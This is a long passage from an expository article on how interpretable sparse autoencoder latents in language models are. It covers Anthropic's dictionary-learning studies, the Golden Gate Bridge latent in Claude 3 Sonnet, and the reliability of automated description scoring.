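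The answer can be quite different for related methods. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many latents in transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, are close to being single neurons. The matching neuron's activity predicted when each of these latents would fire, with a median accuracy score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A clear label for one of them may therefore be as much evidence about the original neuron as about the method.

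Bricken's team also looked for a counterpart to A/1/3450 in the second model. The closest was B/1/1334, whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of A/1/3450. Across the whole dictionary, the median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Latents were therefore more reproducible than neurons, though the team called agreement between two models with the same design and training text the "most minimal version of universality".

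The latents' effects on the output agreed much less. The two Arabic latents' effects on next-token scores had a correlation of only 0.23. Both promoted Arabic tokens, but they also had many small effects on other tokens, and these were largely unrelated in the two models. In an extreme case, two latents for abbreviated names of the PLOS journals fired almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), but their effects were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next in a citation, and their other effects were apparently interference from superposition.

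The team checked whether such differences mattered by comparing effects only on the tokens that actually came next. Latents with similar firing patterns mostly helped to predict the same tokens, which is evidence that the matches are real. It also means that many of a latent's effects are unrelated to its label.

### Rating latents chosen at random

The team could not write a detector for each ordinary latent, so it relied on human judgement. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored 162 randomly chosen latents and neurons without being told which were which. The scores covered 412 bands of their activation ranges.

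The team spread the bands evenly over the whole range because it thought its earlier work had focused too much on top examples, which can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic.

Jermyn first formed an interpretation from the examples and the promoted tokens, then gave points under five headings.

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
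| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens did not fit, whether their effects differed clearly in size from those that did | 0–1 |
| How narrow the interpretation was | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14 because a perfect score for the promoted tokens rules out the extra point. The median band from a latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable but called this threshold very subjective.

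A band can earn at most 3 + 5 + 3 = 11 points without any for promoted tokens, so a score of 12 requires some agreement between what activates a latent and what it promotes. So at least half of the latents' bands had promoted tokens that supported the interpretation to some degree. This is better evidence than a plausible reading of example texts alone.

The size of the gap is less informative than its direction, because a rater who cannot form any interpretation of a neuron gives it 0, not 3 or 4. Latents also had the advantage of being sparse. On random text in a related test, neurons were active on 46 per cent of tokens on average and latents on 12 per cent. Something active on nearly half of all tokens is unlikely to stand for one narrow concept across its range. The team's control on a model with shuffled weights helps test how much of the latents' clarity comes from the method itself.

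The more serious weakness is that all the ratings came from one person, Jermyn, who was an author and had helped write the rubric. Not knowing which units were latents guards against deliberate favouritism, but someone familiar with the project could often guess that a jumble of unrelated texts came from a neuron. Jermyn also used the same examples to form each interpretation and to judge it, so the scores do not measure how well the interpretations would predict new firings.

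One rater's habits probably don't explain the whole difference, though. Latents also did better than neurons in the team's automated tests, in which Claude used written descriptions to predict activity it had not seen. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), a later study of how models store facts, gave latents an interpretability score of about 0.6, roughly four times that of neurons.

### Why clarity falls at low strengths

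In Jermyn's ratings of individual bands, as with the Arabic latent, strong firings fitted the interpretation better than weak ones. Bricken's team suggested that this may be because the autoencoder found a direction at a slight angle to the one the model uses.

Suppose the angle is 20 degrees and the latent fires when its reading exceeds 0.5. When the right concept is present at strength 10, the reading is 10 × cos 20°, or about 9.4. Suppose also that an unrelated property lies along the direction in which the latent is tilted. When that property is present at strength 10 without the concept, the reading is 10 × sin 20°, or about 3.4. The latent fires in both cases, but only the concept can produce the strongest firings, so the latent would look perfect if judged by its top examples.

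On this account, the weak firings are errors that a better autoencoder could remove. The matching Arabic latent in the second model weakly supports this, since it was more specific at strengths between 0 and 1. If the weak, non-Arabic firings were essential to how such models represent Arabic script, we would expect them equally in both models. But a comparison of only two latents is limited evidence.

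The team also acknowledged that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations". In that case, the label would describe only what activates the latent most strongly. The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a misaligned latent and a polysemantic one would both have clear examples at strong activations and confusing examples at weak ones.

### How much of the model the result covers

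The study gives good reason to think that latents in this model were easier to interpret than neurons, including at moderate activation strengths. It does not establish what share of the dictionary is interpretable. The ratings left out the 11 per cent of latents that were dead or fired extremely rarely. The team reported that almost none of the extremely rare latents in its dictionaries were interpretable.

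In a short public summary, Bricken and colleagues nevertheless described "more than 4000 features which separately represent things like DNA sequences", legal language and nutrition statements, although only 3,636 features remained after the exclusions.

Such exclusions could matter far more in other dictionaries. Nanda's replication confirmed the main result, that a significant fraction of latents were interpretable, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder weights, and 95 per cent of them fired at once on one input. Nanda could not work out what they responded to. Leaving them out would make sense for many purposes, but a finding about "most latents" would then describe less than half of the dictionary.

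Some of the layer's activity is also missing from the dictionary. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, raised this to 94.5 per cent. They warned that such percentages probably overstate the autoencoder's success, because a new model with a much smaller layer could achieve similar ones. The percentages also don't measure how much of the recovered performance comes from interpretable latents.

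These results come from a layer of 512 neurons. The team saw applying the method to the largest models as one of its most important next steps, and expected it to take a lot of compute. For a single layer of 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters.

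## The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken's team had left open whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large commercial model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that the method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to the public. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, from the widest of their three dictionaries, became the best-known sparse autoencoder latent.

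"Scaling Monosemanticity" opens its case for interpretable latents with the Golden Gate Bridge latent and three others, which respond to brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The paper prints five of the bridge latent's top 20 passages, and all five name the bridge. The main text calls the larger linked sample random, but according to the appendix, the software draws it from evenly spaced bands of activation strength, so strong activations are overrepresented there too. The team chose these four simple cases to make automated scoring more reliable, and said they do not represent the other latents.

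The five passages leave open what else activates the latent, which mentions of the bridge it misses, and how it affects Claude's answers.

### How well the firings fit the label

The detectors that Bricken's team used don't work for concepts such as neuroscience, so Templeton and colleagues used a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to score how well each label matched the passages on which its latent fired.

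| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The concept has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | The connection is vague, or lies far from the highlighted text |
| 2 | The highlighted text is loosely connected to the concept, or the text near it is connected |
| 3 | The label clearly fits the highlighted text |

Opus scored how well about 1,000 firings of each latent matched its label, and the team checked some of the scores by hand. The strongest firings all matched well, but the scores fell as the firings got weaker. The bridge latent fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Weak firings of the transit latent included mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for a part.

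The team offered several explanations. The strength of the activation might reflect Claude's confidence that the concept is present, or the latent might fire weakly on related ideas. The autoencoder might have separated the concepts badly, or other properties might interfere inside Claude. The label might also be slightly wrong. If weak firings indicate related ideas, then a weak response to Alcatraz is correct and the label is just too narrow, but if they come from interference, that response is an error. The team did not test which explanation was right.

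Robert Aizi, in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, read the team's chart less favourably. Aizi estimated by eye, rather than from counts, that fewer than 10 per cent of the bridge latent's firings, and possibly only 1 per cent, were strong enough for the label to fit. On this reading, the median firing scored 0. That would be a serious problem for the label, because even a vague connection earns a 1, so related landmarks could explain only a minority of the firings.

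### Texts the latents miss

Templeton and colleagues said they had more trouble measuring sensitivity, because it is hard to collect an unbiased set of texts about a concept. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge through the model in several languages. In each of the six the paper shows, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, the bridge latent had the highest average activity of any latent. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

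These results show that the latent doesn't respond only to the English name. They are weaker evidence of its sensitivity, since the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is about as clear a case as one could find. Aizi suggested testing this further by searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how strongly the latent fires each time.

Two months after the paper, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described a broader test, with a warning to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 passages of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each of the four concepts. Too few passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge to judge that latent. The other three did not activate on most passages rated 9 or 10, even though activation on any token would have counted. For example, the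 brain sciences latent did not activate on a passage about the growth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system, nor did the tourist attractions latent on one about Angkor Wat.

Some other latents were more sensitive. One for the history of tourist attractions fired on every passage rated 9 or above for that concept. But greater sensitivity sometimes came with lower specificity. The latent that responded to the most brain science passages seemed to concern experiments on human subjects, whether or not they involved the brain. Another fired near the word "brain", often where the original latent did not fire. Anthropic took this as some evidence that several latents represent a broad topic together, but could not account for every clear case even with a group of latents.

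The bridge latent may be more sensitive than the other three, because a single landmark is a much narrower concept than brain science. But it too is active alongside related latents. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", it is the most active latent, and the next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases that include "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks. The five have somewhat different labels but carry much of the same information.

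### Concepts without a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their widest dictionary. They searched for each concept by giving the model a prompt that named it and taking the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then described each latent, and a person judged whether any description referred specifically to the concept. This method could miss a latent that ranked below the top five or had a vague description, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher.

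Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in text. The team checked this with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In a dictionary with N working latents, a concept had about an even chance of having its own latent if it appeared roughly once in N tokens. For the widest dictionary, that was about once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents to have an even chance.

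A concept with no latent of its own may still be present in the reconstruction. In the team's example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State could together specify New York City.

Aizi also doubted that the method finds the same concepts consistently. The team listed 22 safety-related latents from its narrowest dictionary, and Aizi found counterparts for only seven of them in the list from its widest. A commenter replied that the lists were probably not exhaustive and that a fuller search would find more matches, which is a reasonable objection because the lists were a selection.

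### What happens when the latent is turned up

To steer Claude, the team fixed the latent's strength at every token. They kept the part of the activation vector that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, so the intervention changed only that latent. When they set the bridge latent to ten times its maximum observed strength, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic put a steered version of the model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If a user asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

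The effect is good evidence about the decoder direction. The team had chosen the label by looking only at texts on which the latent fired, then steered the model on prompts where it was inactive, so the results could have contradicted the label. The latent's role at ordinary strengths is much less clear. The team usually had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results, and at around 100 times the observed maximum the output typically became nonsense. They suspected that a latent normally fires together with related ones, so changing it alone has too little effect. If so, the bridge latent at a natural strength is only one of several latents that jointly influence the output.

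Another latent in the paper passed more demanding tests. It fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose, which ruled out "typos" as a label. It also fired on a division by zero, which ruled out "typos in code" and supported "errors in code". When the team held the latent at three times its maximum activation, Claude invented an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, Claude gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

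The team also tested whether simpler methods could steer the model as well as the latent did. For seven concepts, they built a steering vector by subtracting the model's activity on one or two counterexamples from its activity on one or two examples. This vector worked about as well as the latent for two concepts and failed for the other five. However, the team had picked these seven concepts because steering with the latent worked for them, and they noted that simple methods might do as well or better with more examples.

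### Random latents against random neurons

These cases don't show how clear a typical latent is, so Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. They used the same kind of automated test as Bricken's team, with Claude 3 Opus describing each unit and predicting its activity. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average. They also scored higher than neurons from the previous layer on the 0-to-3 scale above.

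This is the paper's best evidence that its clear latents are not just lucky finds. But a higher average does not show what share of latents fit their labels, especially since the neurons are a low standard for comparison. In a separate sample of 50 neurons that the team inspected by hand, most responded to several unrelated contexts.

The team also checked whether the latents were copies of neurons. For 82 per cent of the latents in a random sample from the narrowest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Aizi objected that 0.3 is far higher than chance would produce, because correlations in a simulation with random numbers never reached 0.02. But a correlation of 0.3 means the neuron accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in the latent (0.3² = 0.09). The latents are clearly related to individual neurons, but most are far from being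 copies of them.

### Do the weak firings matter?

Templeton and colleagues defended their labels with the usual argument for relying on top examples, which is that a latent's strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

Aizi replied that this depends on how the latent is used. Strong firings are enough for someone who wants to turn a latent up to change the model's behavior, but someone who wants to shut the model down whenever its "code error" latent fires would get false alarms.

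In the discussion under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a commenter raised a related problem for tracing a model's computations. Suppose a later latent adds the bridge latent and a latent for positive sentiment. A researcher who understands only the bridge latent's strong activations can't explain what the later latent is doing when both inputs are weak.

In the paper's data, the most active latents are often not the ones that most affect the output. The team gave Claude the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off each active latent in turn to see how much this changed the preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. The latents for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were both among the five most influential, but ranked 97th and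 70th by activity. Over this prompt and one other, the correlation between a latent's activity and its effect was 0.12. An estimate that also accounts for how sensitive the output is to each latent's decoder direction had a correlation of about 0.81 with the effect.

This result is a reason to be cautious about reading a model's "thoughts" from a list of its most active latents. But it doesn't directly refute the team's defence, because it compares different latents with one another, and the California latent could have ranked 97th even while firing near its own maximum. The team also called the example somewhat cherry-picked.

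A closer test compares strong and weak activity in the same unit. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) did this for ResNet-50, an image classifier, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They switched off one neuron at a time and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each image.

| Images, ranked by how strongly they activate the neuron | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
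|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2 per cent had nearly eight times the effect of an average image, which supports the view that strong activity matters more. But the other images accounted for more than 98 per cent of the total effect. One neuron responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so anyone looking only at its top examples would have missed half of what it did.

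These figures come from neurons in an image model. Latents fire much more rarely than those neurons, so their effects may be more concentrated. Repeating the measurement on the bridge latent would show how much of its influence comes from firings that fit its label. For now, the label is well supported when the latent fires strongly but doubtful when it fires more weakly.

An evaluation on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, weights examples by activation as a compromise. The score mainly reflects strong activations, so it could hide the false alarms that worried Aizi.

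### Does a clear label predict useful steering?

The bridge latent has both a clear label and a strong effect on the output. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether clear labels and strong effects generally go together. They used 90 autoencoders for three open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. The autoencoders covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, with about 16,000 latents each.

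The researchers measured interpretability with an automated test similar to the one used on Claude's latents. To test steering, they amplified 100 latents per autoencoder while the model answered ordinary requests. A language model then judged whether each answer expressed the concept, followed the request and read fluently, giving 0 to 2 points for each criterion. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any criterion scores 0 overall. A model that writes about a bridge in response to every request might therefore not score well.

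The researchers compared the autoencoders in pairs and calculated Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 if the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no relationship. The coefficient was 0.298, so if ties are ignored, the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

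The coefficient depended strongly on sparsity. It was 0.54 with about 50 latents active per token, but 0.18 and no longer clearly different from zero with 160 or 320. The Claude dictionaries, with just under 300 active latents at most, would fall in or below this range, although results from small models may not apply to Claude. Part of the association may come from the labels. The judge scored the steered answers against the written description, so a bad description could lower both scores even if the latent had a strong and consistent effect.

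Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token, a measure that doesn't use the label. Average steering scores at least doubled for all three models, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40. Some of this gain may be inflated, because they tried several groups of latents and kept the best one for each autoencoder. Among the selected latents, the coefficient fell to 0.08, which is not clearly different from zero, though for the TopK design it was still clearly positive, at 0.47. The overall result doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that interpretability might even be harmful for the best steering latents.

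The study shows that an autoencoder's interpretability score poorly predicts how well its latents steer, and that directly measuring a latent's effect on the output is a better predictor. Because the study compares whole autoencoders, it doesn't show whether the more interpretable of two latents in the same dictionary will steer better.

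## Written descriptions scored by language models

People named the Golden Gate Bridge latent after reading texts that activated it. Nobody can do that for millions of latents, so for most labels a language model reads the texts that activate a latent and writes a description. A model, sometimes the same one, then uses only the description to predict where the latent fires in other texts. The automated interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions.

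This score depends on the description, the model making the predictions and the texts in the test, as well as on the latent.

### Simulation scoring

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach for neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short description of when a neuron activates, based on passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token. It then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of another passage. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

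This correlation mostly reflects strong firings. Suppose a neuron's firing strengths on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the model predicts 10 for the third token and 0 for the others. The prediction misses one of the two firings, but the correlation is still 0.97.

GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 of the descriptions, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The OpenAI team called most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting". A short description can't cover a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, so the low scores are unsurprising.

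Simulation takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually test each description on a small sample that mixes the text where the latent fires most strongly with random text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that this biases the score towards strong firings. OpenAI likewise took a score of 0.8 to mean that a description explains most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", which is a narrower claim than explaining most of its behaviour.

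The method also tends to give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Leo Gao, a co-author of the 2023 paper, noticed this after finding a neuron for "don't stop". A 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group that later published Paulo's study, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every firing (high recall) but also predicts many that don't happen, such as on "bus stop" (low precision). It can still earn a high simulation score because few test passages contain "bus stop".

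Gao and colleagues warned in their 2024 paper on autoencoders that descriptions which match text where the latent does not fire become a bigger problem as latents become rarer and more specific. Their wildcard patterns make these false matches easier to measure, because a program can search any amount of text and count them. A simple description can also miss text where the latent does fire. One of their patterns was nearly always right where it matched but missed 44 per cent of the latent's firings.

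### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced the strength estimates with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a model gets the description and a few short passages, and predicts which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are in special brackets, and the model predicts whether the latent activates on them. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 latents by fuzzing costs an estimated $676, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

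Llama wrote each description from 40 passages of 32 tokens. The test used 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that did not. The activating passages included ten from each decile of activation strength. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

| What the description was for | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, Llama 3.1 8B, width 262,000 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
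| Latents, Gemma 2 9B, width 131,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Latents, Gemma 2 9B, width 16,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Descriptions of latents scored clearly higher than descriptions of neurons, even after the researchers made the neurons sparser. But the median description for the wider Gemma dictionary was right only about three-quarters of the time, roughly halfway between chance and a perfect score. Descriptions that a person wrote for 100 latents scored no higher, at 0.75 and 0.74.

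Different tests catch different mistakes. One latent's description, "verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal or descriptive writing", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could see that a marked "is" fitted the description, but the description was too vague about which sentences with such verbs activate the latent. Another description, of web addresses containing search parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, which required the model to predict which parts of each address activated the latent.

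People also rated how well 81 of the descriptions fitted the passages. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The automated scores broadly agree with human judgement, but not closely enough to settle whether a single latent's description is right.

### How the test texts change the score

In a made-up version of the "stop" example, the latent fires strongly on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and weakly on some other words in the same position, such as "quit". Each test has 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't. Of the 50 weak firings, 20 are on "stop" and 30 are on other words. The near misses all contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "bus stop", and the random passages don't contain it.

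| Passages that activate the latent | Passages that don't | Score for "the word 'stop'" | Score for "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest firings | Random text | 100% | 100% |
| Weak firings | Random text | 70% | 70% |
| Strongest firings | Near misses | 50% | 100% |
| Weak firings | Near misses | 20% | 70% |

The easiest test gives both descriptions a perfect score. Tests on weak firings show that neither description covers the whole activation range, but only tests on near misses show that the first is too broad. The same label for the same latent can therefore score 100 per cent on one test and 20 per cent on another.

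The tests by Paulo and colleagues are a mixture of the first two rows, because they cover the whole activation range but use random text for contrast. Most latents fire on less than 0.1 per cent of the text, so random passages rarely include a near miss. The researchers suggest taking near misses from texts that activate latents with similar decoder directions. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions failed to distinguish between such latents.

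The description also depends on which examples are shown to the model that writes it. For one latent, a description based on top examples mentioned only buffers that separate or protect things. A description based on the whole activation range added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", which raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The latent also responds to similar spellings, although the narrower description sounds more like a concept.

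A wider sample can also hide a pattern. For a latent about food and leftovers, the top examples led to a sensible description that scored 0.89 on both tests, while examples from the whole range led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. Overall, though, sampling from the whole range helped slightly, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 against 0.73 for top examples.

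### Judging latents without descriptions

A low score may mean that the latent is incoherent or that the description is bad. Asking people to judge the latents directly helps distinguish the two.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, introduced the JumpReLU autoencoder, which learns a threshold for each latent and sets any strength below it to zero. Human raters judged randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders and found them similarly interpretable. Simulation scores also showed little difference between the three designs. The rated dictionaries had about 131,000 latents each and came from three layers of Gemma 2 9B. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the report on a large public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2, reproduces the ratings.

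The random selection helps, but the finding only compares the three designs, which could get similar ratings whether they were all good or all mediocre. Latents that fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens tended to be less interpretable. They made up less than 0.06 per cent of a dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents, so a random sample would rarely include one.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, turned the judgement into a test with right and wrong answers. The participant sees five short passages, four of which activate the same latent at similar strengths. The fifth, the intruder, activates only other latents. If the passages that activate the latent share a recognisable pattern, the participant should be able to pick out the intruder without describing the pattern.

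The researchers took the test themselves on 105 latents from a small model, SmolLM2. They found the intruder 64 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and 78 per cent of the time when the other passages were among those on which the latent fired most strongly. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the intruder, they recognised it about 55 per cent of the time, since 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.64. Their accuracy was above 80 per cent on a third of the latents and below 30 per cent on one in seven.

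Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy. People mostly did better than the model, which suggests that the model was not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. For the same latents, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores and 0.48 with detection scores. Fuzzing is therefore a reasonable substitute for human judgement of whether a latent's firings belong together, and detection is a weaker one.

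However, the intruder is a random passage, so the test has the same weakness as detection with random text. A person could easily separate four uses of "stop" from a passage about gardening without noticing the missing "don't". The markings may also help the person spot the intruder, because they show where the latent fired in the four matching passages but are on random words in the intruder, which may look odd.

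A variant of the test compares strong and weak firings. All five passages activate the latent, but one is from a different part of its activation range. If the latent stood for a single concept that is either present or absent, the odd passage should be nearly impossible to identify. When four passages were from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51 per cent of the time. Paulo and Belrose concluded that most latents can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. Llama did no better than guessing when the odd passage was a strong firing among weak ones, though it should have found that passage about as easily if the latents represented single concepts that come in degrees.

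### Bad descriptions and bad latents

Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed descriptions by hand in a project for the research programme SPAR. They used Delphi, EleutherAI's software for this pipeline, to describe the first 50 latents of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, and 19 of the 50 descriptions failed their review. To pass, a description had to cover most of the latent's firings, stay accurate on edge cases, have clear boundaries, mention any clear effect on the output, and be short.

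| Fault | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input when the latent was really about the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One of the wrong descriptions was "short substrings", for a latent that fired on tokens ending in "u". One of the overlong ones was 89 words long, and the reviewers could say the same thing in 14. The order of latents in a dictionary is usually arbitrary, so the first 50 are probably similar to a random sample. But with only 50, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

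These are mostly faults in the descriptions, but new descriptions by interpretability researchers scored lower than Delphi's in a study by Parkhamchuk and Payne. The researchers had tools for testing prompts and steering. On the 27 latents scored for every method, their descriptions averaged 58 per cent on detection, against 85 per cent for Delphi's. For one latent, "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 per cent, while a more detailed human description that also mentioned "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 per cent.

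The reviewers think the human descriptions were more accurate, but that their many qualifications made them harder for the judging model to apply. This is plausible, but some of the descriptions could also have been wrong. One scored 30.5 per cent on detection, well below chance, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. In Paulo's study, human descriptions scored as well as automatic ones, so the difference may come from how people write when they try to cover every edge case. In either case, choosing descriptions by score alone would favour short, broad ones.

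An AI agent that the reviewers built to improve descriptions had the same problem. It could test its ideas on new text, but for one latent it reworded the description 45 times to gain 2 per cent, without investigating further.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) got more out of an agent in *SAGE*. Their system proposes several descriptions of a latent, writes sentences that should activate it if a description is right, checks what happens, and revises. Neuronpedia's label for one unit was English contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no response, and narrowed the label to "can't". (This unit was from a transcoder, but the same check works for a latent.)

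The researchers compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten random units from each of four layers in three models, using GPT-5 to write the descriptions for both. They used two scores. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on passages that activate the unit at high, medium and low strength. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written by a model from the description alone, that activate the unit at more than half its highest strength in the top ten examples.

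Averaged over the 12 layers, SAGE raised predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71 and nearly doubled generative accuracy, from 0.30 to 0.59. Much of the failure had therefore come from the earlier descriptions, a problem barely visible in predictive accuracy, the usual kind of score. Generative accuracy favours SAGE, since the agent had already practised writing sentences that activate the unit. The sample was also small, and in one layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, even the improved descriptions succeeded only 23 per cent of the time.

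Other evidence suggests that the latents themselves cause more of the failures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built *DECODE*, a tool that helps experts work out why a description fails. For each latent, the expert compares 20 passages from across the activation range with descriptions by three models. The descriptions are at fault if they miss a pattern that the passages share, but if the passages have no visible pattern, the expert classes the latent as noisy.

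Three experts each used the tool on a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B. They classed 45 to 51 per cent of the latents as well explained and 43 to 46 per cent as noisy. They judged the description to be at fault for only 5 to 9 per cent of latents.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because each expert gave a final label to only about 100 latents by hand and a classifier labelled the rest. As a check, one of the researchers labelled 233 latents with help from Claude. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 against these labels, and the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The hand labels still show the same pattern, since the experts together blamed a noisy latent 61 times and the description 20 times. "Noisy" may also be too harsh for some latents, because a latent can have a clear effect on the output even if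 the inputs that activate it seem unrelated.

Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with fixed cutoffs on the scores. This classed 58 per cent of the noisy latents in the checked sample as well explained. The cutoff was an average score of 0.35, which is lenient because guessing gives 0.5. A stricter cutoff would have let fewer noisy latents through but also rejected more of the good descriptions.

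### What a high score supports

A high detection or fuzzing score is good evidence that a description captures something that a latent's firings share and random text lacks. If the test covers the whole activation range, the evidence applies to weak firings too. A high-scoring description is a useful starting point for finding and testing a latent, but it is not enough to predict when the latent will fire in ordinary text.

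Suppose a description scores 0.9, with the same error rate on passages that activate the latent and passages that don't. If the latent fires in one passage in 1,000, it will fire in 1,000 of a million passages. Predictions based on the description will correctly identify 900 of those, but will also wrongly include 10 per cent of the other 999,000, or 99,900. Fewer than one in 100 of the predicted firings would be real. Another description with the same score might make nearly all its errors by missing real firings, so the firings predicted from it would be correct far more often. Researchers who report the two error rates separately let readers tell these cases apart.

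A high score also can't show that the latent is the only one for its concept, or that it reflects something the model learned, since latents from networks with random weights can score well too. It doesn't establish that the latent affects the output either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons to test whether each neuron fired on all the texts that referred to the described concept and no others, and whether it played a causal role in how the model handled that concept. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal support.

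Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between a latent's fuzzing score and how well a description could capture the effect of increasing the latent's activation. One latent scored only 0.6 on detection because the inputs that activated it had no simple pattern, but when the researchers activated it themselves, the model produced words about reputation. Discarding low-scoring latents would have removed this one, even though its effect on the output is easy to describe.

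## First-letter latents that skip some of their words

A latent's example texts and the usual automated tests of its description reveal few of the texts it misses. The tests mostly use random passages for contrast, which seldom contain the concept. To count misses, researchers need a concept for which they can list every text that should activate the latent.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied first-letter spelling because a short program can list every token that begins with S, whereas nobody can list every text about a topic such as brain science. Chanin and colleagues presented the study at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2025.

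### A concept with an answer key

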